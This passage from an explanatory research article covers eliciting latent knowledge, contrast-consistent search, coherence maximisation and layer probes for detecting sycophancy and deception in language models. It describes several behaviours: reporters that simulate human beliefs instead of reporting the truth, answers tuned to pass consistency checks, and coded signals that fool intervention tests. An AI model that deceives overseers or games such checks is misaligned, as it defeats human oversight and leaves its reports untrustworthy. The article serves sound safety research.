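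When X is present, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person watching one of those videos would think that either the vault stopped the thief or someone tampered with the camera, with both equally likely. The human simulator therefore splits the videos evenly between the two explanations, while the direct translator reports what the predictor inferred.

| In situations with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
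|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Reports that the diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Reports both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Would report both if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

(The simulator's 0.5% seems to be the share among videos that look safe. Among all situations with X it would be about 0.25%, which makes the contrast slightly stronger.)

The simulator hardly ever reports both tampering and a safe diamond, because either one explains the video and leaves no reason to infer the other. The translator's answers about tampering and the diamond's safety are independent, as the two are in the predictor's model.

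The trainer can detect this without labels. She samples many situations and has the reporter say, for each one, whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. She counts how often each of the 16 possible combinations of answers occurs. Suppose she finds that the diamond looks safe far more often with X than people would expect, so X must help with either tampering or defence. A strong negative correlation between the two is then a sign that the reporter is reasoning with the human's model, and the trainer penalises it. If the diamond looked safe less often than people expected, she would penalise a positive correlation instead.

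### Passing every check a person can apply

The breaker responds with a reporter that plays what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". It starts from the human simulator's answers, searches for sets of properties that would show a suspicious correlation, and changes its answers to remove the correlation. In the example, it could report tampering in 29.3% of the situations with X, a safe diamond in 29.3%, and both in 8.6%. Tampering and safety now look unrelated, since 0.293 × 0.293 is about 0.086, and together they still account for the 50% of videos that look safe. But the reporter now reports a safe diamond about 29 times as often as the diamond is really safe.

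This reporter has to know whether people expect the diamond to look safe too often or too rarely in order to shift its answers in the right direction. Finding out seems to require running the predictor on several inputs, which is slow if the predictor is enormous, so a penalty on running time might favor honest translation. The breaker replies that the reporter could use a model of intermediate size. If the human model has size N and the predictor 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N may already reveal many of the human model's errors, and running it many times takes very little computation by comparison.

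Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat consistency checks, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. People usually need something more, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. But Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from watertight. The trainer can choose at random which situations to compare, so the reporter can't predict which other answers it must match, and some check may be so laborious to cheat that honesty is the easiest way to pass it.

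Another proposal uses consistency to fill in part of the reporter. Someone who doesn't know how the predictor represents diamonds may still know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. The trainer could specify a broad family of possible diamond detectors and search it for one that fits those facts. This might take less space than a human simulator, which has to include everything people believe about diamonds. But the family must exclude the human simulator, or the search will return it, and nobody knows a simple way to describe such a family.

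### Continuity and agreement

The contest for ELK strategies produced a version of this idea based on small changes. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen goes up in one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says the diamond is safe, while a direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts. The trainer could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot between situations where the predictor's internal states are close.

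The Alignment Research Center awarded this proposal a prize but also gave a counterexample. A predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences, and inserting the word "not" into one of them would change its internal state slightly but its description of the world greatly. An honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly, while a human simulator's answers could be closer to continuous. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because small differences in the world can also have large effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

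Another proposal was to train many reporters, on different data or from different random starting points, and select those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center replied that this helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and that producing even one would be most of the solution. If training tends to produce human simulators, selecting for agreement favours them. Suppose 15 of 20 reporters are simulators and 5 are translators. When asked about a theft that no person could detect, each simulator agrees with 14 of the other 19 reporters and each translator with only 4.

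### Training on rephrased questions

In weak-to-strong training, the simplest use of consistency is to rewrite each question in several ways and penalise the student when its answers differ. The student still trains on the weak labels, but its loss gains a term such as the squared difference between the probabilities it gives to "yes" for two versions of a question. Burns and colleagues list consistent answers as one property of a good student. Connecting this method to the inconsistency and continuity penalties proposed for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an interpretation.

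Rephrasing avoids the problem with the word "not", because the trainer decides which questions mean the same thing instead of relying on distances between internal states. But it also leaves out the comparison between the ninth and tenth attempts with the screen, which was supposed to expose the human simulator. The attempts are different events, so rewording a question about one never produces a question about the other, and a person fooled by the tenth video would be fooled however the question was worded.

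The method should therefore correct only mistakes that depend on wording. Suppose a weak supervisor gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. On 80 of them, it would answer most rephrasings correctly, and on the other 120 it is wrong however the question is worded. A student trained to answer every version alike would be penalized for copying the 80 mistakes but not the 120. If it corrects all 80 and copies all 120, its accuracy is 88%, which is a PGR of 40% if the ceiling is 100%. People hold many settled false beliefs, so rephrasing may often fail to correct their mistakes.

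### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns, later the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, and three co-authors introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS trains a linear probe without any labels and leaves the language model's weights unchanged:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". Call them x⁺ and x⁻.
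2. Run the model on both and save its internal activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe that turns the activations into a probability p, using this loss for each pair:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rewards confidence, because otherwise a probe could make the first term zero by assigning 50% to everything. If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

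The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the experimenters choose the side that gives the higher accuracy. This makes slight use of correct labels, and an ELK trainer could make the same choice using easy questions.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* argues that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a small classifier on the activations of a frozen model, and this classifier is closer to an ELK reporter than a fine-tuned student is. Comparing CCS to ELK's inconsistency penalty is an interpretation. ELK's penalty is for odd patterns across situations, whereas CCS compares only a statement with its negation.

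Checking that answers to a claim and its negation are consistent cannot separate ELK's two reporters. The human simulator answers from a single coherent model of the world, so if it answers that the diamond is safe, it also rejects the claim that the diamond is gone. Any reasonably consistent person's beliefs would pass the same check. If the breaker's argument carries over to CCS, the method should find whichever self-consistent property is most salient in the activations, which could be the truth, an irrelevant pattern in the text or a particular person's beliefs.

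### Features that satisfy the loss as well as truth does

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can minimize the loss by reporting any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value.

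They also prove that any probe can be changed to give arbitrary answers without changing its loss. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value reverses an answer, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The proof uses a corrected loss that treats both pairs alike. The original loss is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second, because it favours low probabilities for no good reason.

These theorems prove that the bad probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into two clusters. For the main results, they used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each probe from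 50 random starting points.

The simplest test used film reviews that the probe should sort into positive and negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each. All the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. PCA and k-means detected the added word instead. A substantial number of the CCS probes also detected it, with 100% accuracy, but others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting points.

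The test closest to the human simulator replaced the random words with someone's opinion. The text introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then said whether she thought the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues chose her opinion at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's real sentiment poorly. This resembles the altered weak-to-strong tasks in which each question stated the supervisor's opinion and the PGR fell to 0.002. CCS had no labels pushing it towards Alice's opinion, so the opinion's prominence in the activations was enough for the probes to learn it. With a model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her view several times to produce a similarly clear result.

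Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may instead be detecting only whether two words match, since the text contains Alice's "positive" or "negative" and then the label that CCS adds. In that case, the experiment would not show that the probe had found a representation of Alice's beliefs, though the probe would still have missed the sentiment.

Their next experiment avoids this problem by never stating Alice's view of the passage being tested. The task was to identify the topic of a passage. In the worked examples at the start of the prompt, Alice gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new passages about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and they did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers. This is better evidence that a probe can learn a simulated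 person's view instead of the correct answer, although this happened only about half the time.

The probes were also more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not need such an instruction. They also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. PCA doesn't use consistency, so the consistency term in CCS may contribute little, and most of the accuracy may come from pairing statements with their negations.

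Adding more consistency checks might rule out features that track random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would rule out features that track people's beliefs. Representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and many of those beliefs are consistent. Burns had suggested that only a few truth-like features would exist, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be far too many for that.

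### Internal coherence maximisation

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a much richer form of consistency. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a pretrained model label a whole dataset and searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on those labels. They describe this kind of method as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation in which the trainer ignores the weak supervision.

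For a dataset D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of inconsistencies)

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is high when the model can infer each label from the others. This should favour labels that all follow a single concept. Labelling everything "true" is also very predictable, so the inconsistency count is needed too. It uses simple rules, for instance that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right.

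No computer can try every set of labels, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Start with eight examples labelled at random.
2. Pick an example, giving priority to unlabelled ones that a consistency rule connects to labelled ones, and give it the label the model considers most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label conflicts with another, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
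4. Keep the change if U goes up. If U falls by an amount Δ, keep it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually falls.

Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck. A change that lowers U by 5 is accepted 61% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Labelling an example takes two to four steps on average.

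The third step is necessary because conflicts have little weight in the score. Wen and colleagues usually started with α at 50, so reducing the model's probability for a single label from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the score by about 20 points, whereas one conflicting pair lowers it by only 2. Maximising the score without repairing conflicts left many of them in place.

The ELK strategy closest to ICM is again the penalty on inconsistency across inputs, since both methods judge a whole collection of answers at once, though this match is an interpretation. In ELK a person decides whether the pattern of answers is suspicious, while in ICM the model does. The model can notice relationships that no person would, so labels are less likely to pass its checks by accident. But mutual predictability measures whether the labels express one concept, and labels for "true according to a believer in astrology"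 may be as predictable as labels for "true".

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this worry. It argues that ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling all optimise, exactly or approximately, the joint probability that a model gives to its whole set of answers. Maximising this is the same as choosing the answers with the shortest description under the pretrained model. The paper's main theorem is that the method works when the pretrained model's expectations closely approximate the process that generates the data. Applied to ELK, ICM therefore favours the answers that are simplest under the pretrained model. If that model is very good at predicting people, a complete set of human judgements might be simpler under it than the truth.

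### Where coherence maximisation worked and where it failed

Wen and colleagues tested ICM mainly on Llama 3 models. For CCS, they report the best result over all layers and both directions of the probe, which gives CCS an advantage.

| Task | Trained on correct labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
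| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5%, with ordinary human labels | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender from blog posts | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The TruthfulQA result is evidence against the simplest form of the prediction. The questions cover subjects on which many people are wrong, so ICM could have chosen the popular answers, but it mostly chose the right ones. This may be because a great deal of online text corrects these myths. A fact-checker would give the true answers to these questions, so the benchmark can't show whether ICM found the truth or what a fact-checker would say. Llama's training data might also have included the benchmark. Wen and colleagues could not check this, though the untrained model scored only about 60%.

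The blog task goes further, because people were right only 60% of the time on the test questions and ICM did about as well as using correct labels. But little in pretraining would have led the model to represent the annotators' guesses, so this result resembles weak-to-strong training that succeeds when the supervisor's errors are not salient.

The starting labels had a limited effect. On TruthfulQA, starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, because later steps corrected them. This suggests that the model's existing concepts largely determine the outcome, so the method's success depends on whether the most salient concept is the right one.

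ICM's labels also worked better than correct labels with random mistakes added to match ICM's error rate. This looks like the opposite of the weak-to-strong experiments, in which random errors did much less harm than a weak model's errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the model would have made many of the same mistakes anyway.

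Wen and colleagues designed a task to make ICM fail. They wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. The model doesn't associate good poems with the sun, so the result confirms that ICM elicits concepts the model already connects with the task and cannot teach it new ones.

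Without the logical rules against inconsistent labels, ICM almost always gave every example in the Alpaca task the same label, though it rarely did so on TruthfulQA. The rules therefore do more to prevent this trivial solution than to find the truth, and Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of ICM's success.

The remaining failure came from a more realistic test on Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a reward model on those labels. This version splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one part and relabels that part. On average, the reward model did worse than one trained on 5,000 high-quality human labels, although it beat one trained on only 512. On two difficult test sets, most reward models were close to guessing, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66%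 of the time. The human labels probably contained information missing from the model's own concepts. Assistants trained with the two reward models scored about equally overall, but the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

### Stress tests from 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction most directly, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They built datasets with properties that real problems often have and standard benchmarks usually lack. In place of ICM they used bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which needs less compute. In this method, a model repeatedly relabels a set of examples, using its own earlier labels as the prompt. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's, but the results are only indirect evidence about ICM. They also tested CCS, PCA and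 a probe trained on labelled easy questions about which of two numbers is larger.

To test how much salience matters, Canavan and colleagues added features to maths solutions regardless of whether each solution was correct. When a character agreed with one of the two solutions to a problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Accuracy fell most when the added feature was a person's opinion, which is consistent with the human simulator argument, although one set of features is not enough to establish the pattern.

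Canavan and colleagues also used real statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method mostly found it. When the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, nearly all the methods still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The researchers conclude that the methods mainly find the most salient feature, whatever the prompt asks for.

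A group of ensembles was the exception on the political statements. Each summed the scores of at least 128 probes found by PCA. Some gave each probe a positive or negative sign so that it would agree with the rest on most examples, which resembles the contest's proposal to make reporters agree. Others weighted the probes by their accuracy on the easy number questions. Combining many directions may have diluted the political one. Neither kind of ensemble was reliable across the tests, nor was a hybrid that trained one probe on the CCS loss and easy labelled questions together.

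Uneven data caused other problems. CCS subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS and PCA got much worse when all the maths solutions in training were correct. But they did as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong, which this argument doesn't explain.

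Uneven data is likely in the SmartVault, where nearly every training video might show a safe diamond. The closest test used sequences of computer commands, most of them harmless and a few malicious. Canavan and colleagues measured the probability that a method ranks a random harmless sequence above a random malicious one (0.5 is chance). When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, only the probe trained on easy number questions, which did not use the command data, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

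Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. They measured how much of the spread in a method's scores came from the maths, which should be close to 100%. It was below 60% for every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method, including some that were good at the maths. A consistency loss such as the one in CCS encourages confidence about the opinions too, because its second term rewards a confident answer whether or not a correct one exists.

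Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods. Weak labels might have helped on the political statements, since they at least indicate that the task concerns accuracy. An experimenter could check this by having a small model label the same statements and fine-tuning a large model on those labels with a consistency penalty. The test would need two supervisors of equal accuracy, one whose mistakes follow political leaning and one whose mistakes are random. If the argument about consistency is right, the penalty should help with the random mistakes but do little about the political ones, because a student that judges every statement by its politics is also consistent.

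## Probes on earlier layers and penalties for using late-stage computation

Consistency checks evaluate a reporter only by its answers. A trainer can also examine which part of the model those answers come from, because a direct translator and a human simulator need different information.

The SmartVault's predictor works out where the diamond is before it computes the predicted video, which comes last. A direct translator needs only the earlier variables that record the diamond's location, while a human simulator needs the video. Christiano and colleagues call the late variables "downstream" and propose penalising a reporter for depending on them.

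### The penalty and the robber who rigs the camera

The reporter selects which of the predictor's activations to read, and the penalty is the total computation the predictor needed to produce them. Christiano and colleagues compare this to attaching an answering head to a neural network at every layer and preferring the heads that branch off early. A reporter could avoid this penalty by reading only the inputs and computing everything else itself, so they also penalize the reporter's own computation, as in the penalty on running time.

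The pseudocode combines the two penalties. The reporter receives the opening video, the actions and the random numbers the predictor used to sample its variables, and it is penalized only for its running time. To use a late variable, it has to recompute everything the variable depends on, so the penalty is automatically larger for late variables.

In one example from the literature, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and long afterwards the screen rips. Suppose the predictor simulates a ten-hour night using 100 units of computation per simulated hour, with the theft in hour 2 and the rip in hour 9. The direct translator can answer "the diamond is gone" after 200 units. The human simulator can't answer until the simulation shows whether a person will see a clue, which takes 900 units.

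The counterexample is a reporter that also stops early, but does so even when it has shown only that a person will *believe* the diamond is safe. If simulating the night takes a lot of computation, a reporter can save much of it by looking for an argument that already settles the answer. With 900 units of simulation still to come, a 50-unit search is worth trying if it has more than about a 6% chance of success. An honest reporter would look only for arguments about the diamond itself.

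The training data contain only questions that people answer confidently and correctly, so the reporter can take this shortcut without being penalized. If it can show that a person is very unlikely to feel sure the diamond is gone, then the answer must be "safe" for any question in the training set. Christiano and colleagues note that the fastest version of the bad reporter stops at exactly this point.

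Suppose a skilled robber rigs the camera in hour 1 to always show the diamond, and will go ahead with the theft in hour 6 only if nobody can detect it. After hour 1, it is already clear that nobody will believe a theft happened, even though it is still unclear whether one will. So the bad reporter answers "safe" after about 150 units, while the direct translator needs 600. The vault's own plan could rig the camera in the same way.

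The counterexample works only if the model can predict what the supervisor will believe using less computation than it needs to determine the truth. This shortcut must also save computation on some of the training questions, or nothing in training would favour it.

Several entrants to the 2022 contest proposed other limits on what a reporter may read. One idea was to penalise the reporter for the number of variables it uses, and another was to train a second model to reconstruct the video from those variables and penalise the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds. The Alignment Research Center answered with a counterexample of the same form, in which determining what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer variables than determining what is true.

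A trainer could instead force the reporter to read a small, fixed set of variables for each question. Then the reporter can't stop wherever is convenient, but those variables may not contain the answer. For example, a predictor might keep a list of claims in some internal language, and the position of each claim could depend on the order in which the predictor identified the facts.

Another prizewinning proposal was to compress the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer many questions but no longer revealed what a person would see. The breaker's counterexample is a compressor that works out what a person would believe and stores only that, which takes very little space because it leaves out everything a person wouldn't understand. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether such a compressor is computationally feasible, and expected the best compressor in practice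 to mix honest translation with human simulation.

### Linear probes as early reporters

The closest experimental method is a linear probe on one of the model's middle layers. Christiano and colleagues themselves made the comparison with heads at every layer, but extending it to probes trained on a weak supervisor's labels is an interpretation.

A probe has too little capacity to recompute much, so a penalty on the reporter's own computation is unnecessary. But experimenters usually pick the layer by accuracy, with no penalty for depth. The last layers of a language model prepare the next word, whereas the predictor's last variables describe a video. On a yes-or-no question, the main risk of probing a late layer is therefore that the probe picks up the answer the model is about to write, which may or may not be what a person would believe.

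A probe usually reads a fixed layer and a fixed position in the text, so the objection about fixed variables applies to probes too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mild example. It trained probes to detect sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Probes that read only the last word of the reply did best, with an AUROC of up to 0.976 (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one). Averaging over the whole reply diluted the signal because the replies shared a template and differed mostly at the end, so the best position to probe depended on how the researchers had written the data.

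### Models that err when Bob is in the prompt

The "quirky" language models are a direct test of whether a probe can find the right answer in a model that gives the wrong one. They were fine-tuned on 12 new datasets to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" appeared.

The basic experiment trains a probe on Alice's prompts with correct labels and tests it on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, a probe that reads the truth and one that reads the model's upcoming answer fit the labels equally well. On Bob's prompts, the model's upcoming answer is often wrong, so the second probe is often wrong too. The SmartVault problem has the same structure, with the human's belief in place of the model's output.

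Probes, especially those on the middle layers, usually gave the correct answer regardless of what the model then wrote. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites this as evidence that models can represent correct answers that their outputs contradict. Logistic regression on *contrast pairs* (texts paired as in contrast-consistent search) worked best, recovering 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

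The 89% is the share of the AUROC gap between Alice's and Bob's prompts that the probe recovered, not the share of questions it got right. Suppose the model's answers have an AUROC of 0.95 with Alice and 0.35 with Bob, where a score below 0.5 is worse than guessing. A probe that recovers 89% of the 0.60 gap scores about 0.88 on Bob's prompts. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, recovery fell to 75%, or an AUROC of 0.80 in this example. The harder questions are closer to what ELK needs. In a separate test, a method that looks for unusual internal activity flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95, without needing to identify the true answer.

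To choose a layer, the experimenters proposed the *earliest informative layer*. They measure each layer's AUROC on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, subtract 0.5 (the AUROC of guessing), and take the first layer that reaches 95% of the best result. If the best AUROC is 0.96, the first layer to reach about 0.94 qualifies. This rule is close to the ELK proposal to prefer heads that branch off early. It doesn't need labels for Bob's prompts, so an ELK trainer could use it.

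A follow-up by EleutherAI suggests that the choice of layer matters more than the choice of probe. The team had designed a successor to contrast-consistent search that scores each direction in the activations on four criteria:

- how widely its scores for different statements are spread;
- how little they change when a statement is reworded;
- whether a statement and its negation get opposite scores;
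- how well it separates examples labelled true from examples labelled false.

The best direction is the leading eigenvector of a single matrix, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. At the earliest informative layer, almost every weighting of the criteria did well as long as it included the first criterion. Averaged over all layers, the best weightings had an AUROC of 0.648 on hard questions with Bob in the prompt, compared with 0.63 for a probe that used only the labels and 0.611 for one that used only spread and negation. The negation criterion hurt the average result. EleutherAI considered the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. One limitation is that the probes read activations at the answer, a position the fine-tuning had not prepared the models for.

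The quirky models probably don't meet the condition of the counterexample. If Bob's mistakes also occur on the easy questions, the correct labels on Alice's prompts already penalise a probe that follows Bob's rule. The remaining bad reporter reads the model's upcoming answer, which the model computes late, so probing earlier layers should help, as both the builder and the breaker would expect. This would change if Bob's rule were a shortcut that took less computation than the right answer and agreed with it on every easy question.

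### Probes trained on a weak model's labels

EleutherAI's weak-to-strong probes gave much worse results. The team trained two kinds of probe, the logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour classifier that it also used to filter labels. Both were trained on activations from layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, with labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B. EleutherAI tested the probes directly on new questions, in place of a fine-tuned student. They occasionally beat the student but did badly on many datasets, with a few PGRs too low to fit on the chart.

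Both probes have a setting that makes them favour whatever is most salient in the activations, and turning it up didn't help. For the nearest-neighbour probe, averaging over more than 50 neighbours made results steadily worse on most datasets. The logistic regression, "when it works at all", did best with the penalty the team already used. The middle layers were slightly better than the early or late ones, which gives some support to probing before the end of the network but none to probing as early as possible.

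The most important difference from the quirky experiments is that in weak-to-strong training the errors are in the labels, so changing the layer doesn't remove them. A quirky model's errors appear in its output, after the layer that the probe reads, so a probe on an earlier layer can avoid them. In weak-to-strong training, an early layer helps only if it represents the truth in a usable form and doesn't represent the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. The probes that Burns and colleagues trained on science questions copied their supervisors for a similar reason.

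The models also differ, since the quirky models had been fine-tuned on their tasks while Llama 3 8B was only pretrained. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the correct answer easier to extract with a probe, so part of EleutherAI's shortfall may come from the frozen model rather than the weak labels. A probe trained on correct labels at the same layer would separate the two causes.

The scores also differ in what they compare. The 89% compares one model with itself under two prompts, and a PGR compares a small model with a large one. A probe can have a low PGR simply because a linear classifier cannot match the fine-tuned ceiling.

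### Which becomes readable first

To check whether the counterexample's condition holds, an experimenter needs to know the layers at which the truth and the supervisor's belief each become readable. Recent studies of deception and sycophancy measure parts of this.

Some evidence suggests that models represent the correct answer before a wrong one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that classified clearly true and false statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and notes that later layers can still produce a wrong answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) gave each layer two scores, one for the correct answer and one for a wrong opinion stated by the user. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the preference shifted to the user's opinion at around layer 19, and the opinion affected the model's predicted answers most at around layer 23. A reporter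 that read the model's preferred answer would therefore have done better before layer 19 than after it. But these scores only measure which answer the model prefers. A probe might have been able to read the user's opinion much earlier, because it was in the prompt.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) comes closer to the worrying case. Its probes sorted texts into those that rejected the user's view, stayed neutral or flattered the user. They were 95.3% accurate at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the earliest layer tested, and at most 97.3% accurate at later layers. Compared with the layer 12 figure for truth, this could suggest that a model represents agreement before truth. The comparison is weak, because the two results come from different texts, and layer 12 is where truth was easiest to read, not the first layer where it could be read.

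The sycophancy probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* worked best much later, at layer 19 of 32. Among the examples that did not count as sycophantic, 29% were replies that agreed with a user who was right. To tell these from sycophancy, a probe has to combine the reply's position with the truth of the user's claim, which may take more layers. An early probe could then detect that a reply agrees with the user, but not whether the user is right. The counterexample depends on this order, though the study did not set out to test it.

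Deception experiments are harder to interpret. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) asked models whether statements were true, under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Under all three, probes predicted the model's eventual reply best at around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. But if a model always reverses its answer when told to deceive, a probe can predict the reply by detecting whether the statement is true and switching the sign. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it has detected the truth or the reply.

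A probe's depth is also hard to interpret in general. Each layer of these models adds its result to a running total, so information that an early layer computed stays available later. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore does not take a probe's most accurate layer as the place where a concept forms. Its chosen layer for truthfulness was 14 in Gemma-2-2B but 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. ELK's penalty handles this correctly in principle, because it depends on the earliest computation that contains the information. But if the right layer varies this much between small models, a trainer can't carry a fixed rule such as "read the middle" from one model to another.

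None of these studies shows a supervisor's belief becoming readable before the truth on the same questions. This very likely happens, though, in the tasks that Burns and colleagues altered by writing the supervisor's opinion into each question. The opinion is available as soon as the model has read the sentence stating it, while the truth may take many layers to work out. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, so their results don't show the layer at which either becomes readable.

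A simple experiment could test whether probes on early layers learn the user's opinion instead of the truth. Each prompt would contain a sum and a user's answer to it, and the probe would report whether a proposed answer is correct. The user would sometimes be wrong in testing but always right in training, so the truth and the user's opinion would fit the training labels equally well. The experimenter would train a probe at every layer and count how often each one agreed with the user when the user was wrong. If the counterexample holds in practice, probes in the first few layers will agree with the user and some later ones will give the correct answer. The earliest-informative-layer rule would then pick an early probe that copies the user, because doing so gives perfect accuracy on the training data.

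### Testing a reporter by changing the model

Another contest proposal, from Abram Demski, uses the order of computation without penalising depth. It treats the reporter's answers as handles on the predictor's state:

1. Choose a situation and a question Q, and pick a different answer, such as "the diamond is gone".
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer.
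3. Recompute everything downstream of the change.
4. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state, and have a person judge whether its answers are plausible.

If the reporter is a direct translator, the change should alter the variables that represent the diamond, and recomputing should produce a world where the diamond is missing, along with the consequences. If it is a human simulator, the change alters the predicted video but not what caused it, so the reporter's answers about other moments may not fit its new answer.

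The Alignment Research Center awarded the proposal a prize but gave two counterexamples. The first is a reporter whose answers don't depend on any fixed set of variables, which makes it unclear what to change. The second is a reporter that uses one part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. An altered signal acts as a coded instruction, such as "answer as if the diamond were gone", and the reporter then simulates a human answering under that assumption. Altering the signal takes a smaller change than building a realistic world without a diamond, so the search selects it, and the answers that follow are always plausible.

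Researchers have carried out part of this procedure on language models by pushing activations in the direction a probe has learned. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, could detect sycophancy in several parts of the model, but changing the activations worked best in a small number of middle-layer attention heads, which attended unusually strongly to the user's expressions of doubt. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steering changed sycophancy most effectively at layers 6 to 10, well before the layer where it was best detected. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) focuses on the difference between what a probe can read and what drives behaviour, using the same kind of instructed deception. So a probe's accuracy at a layer doesn't establish that the model uses that information there.

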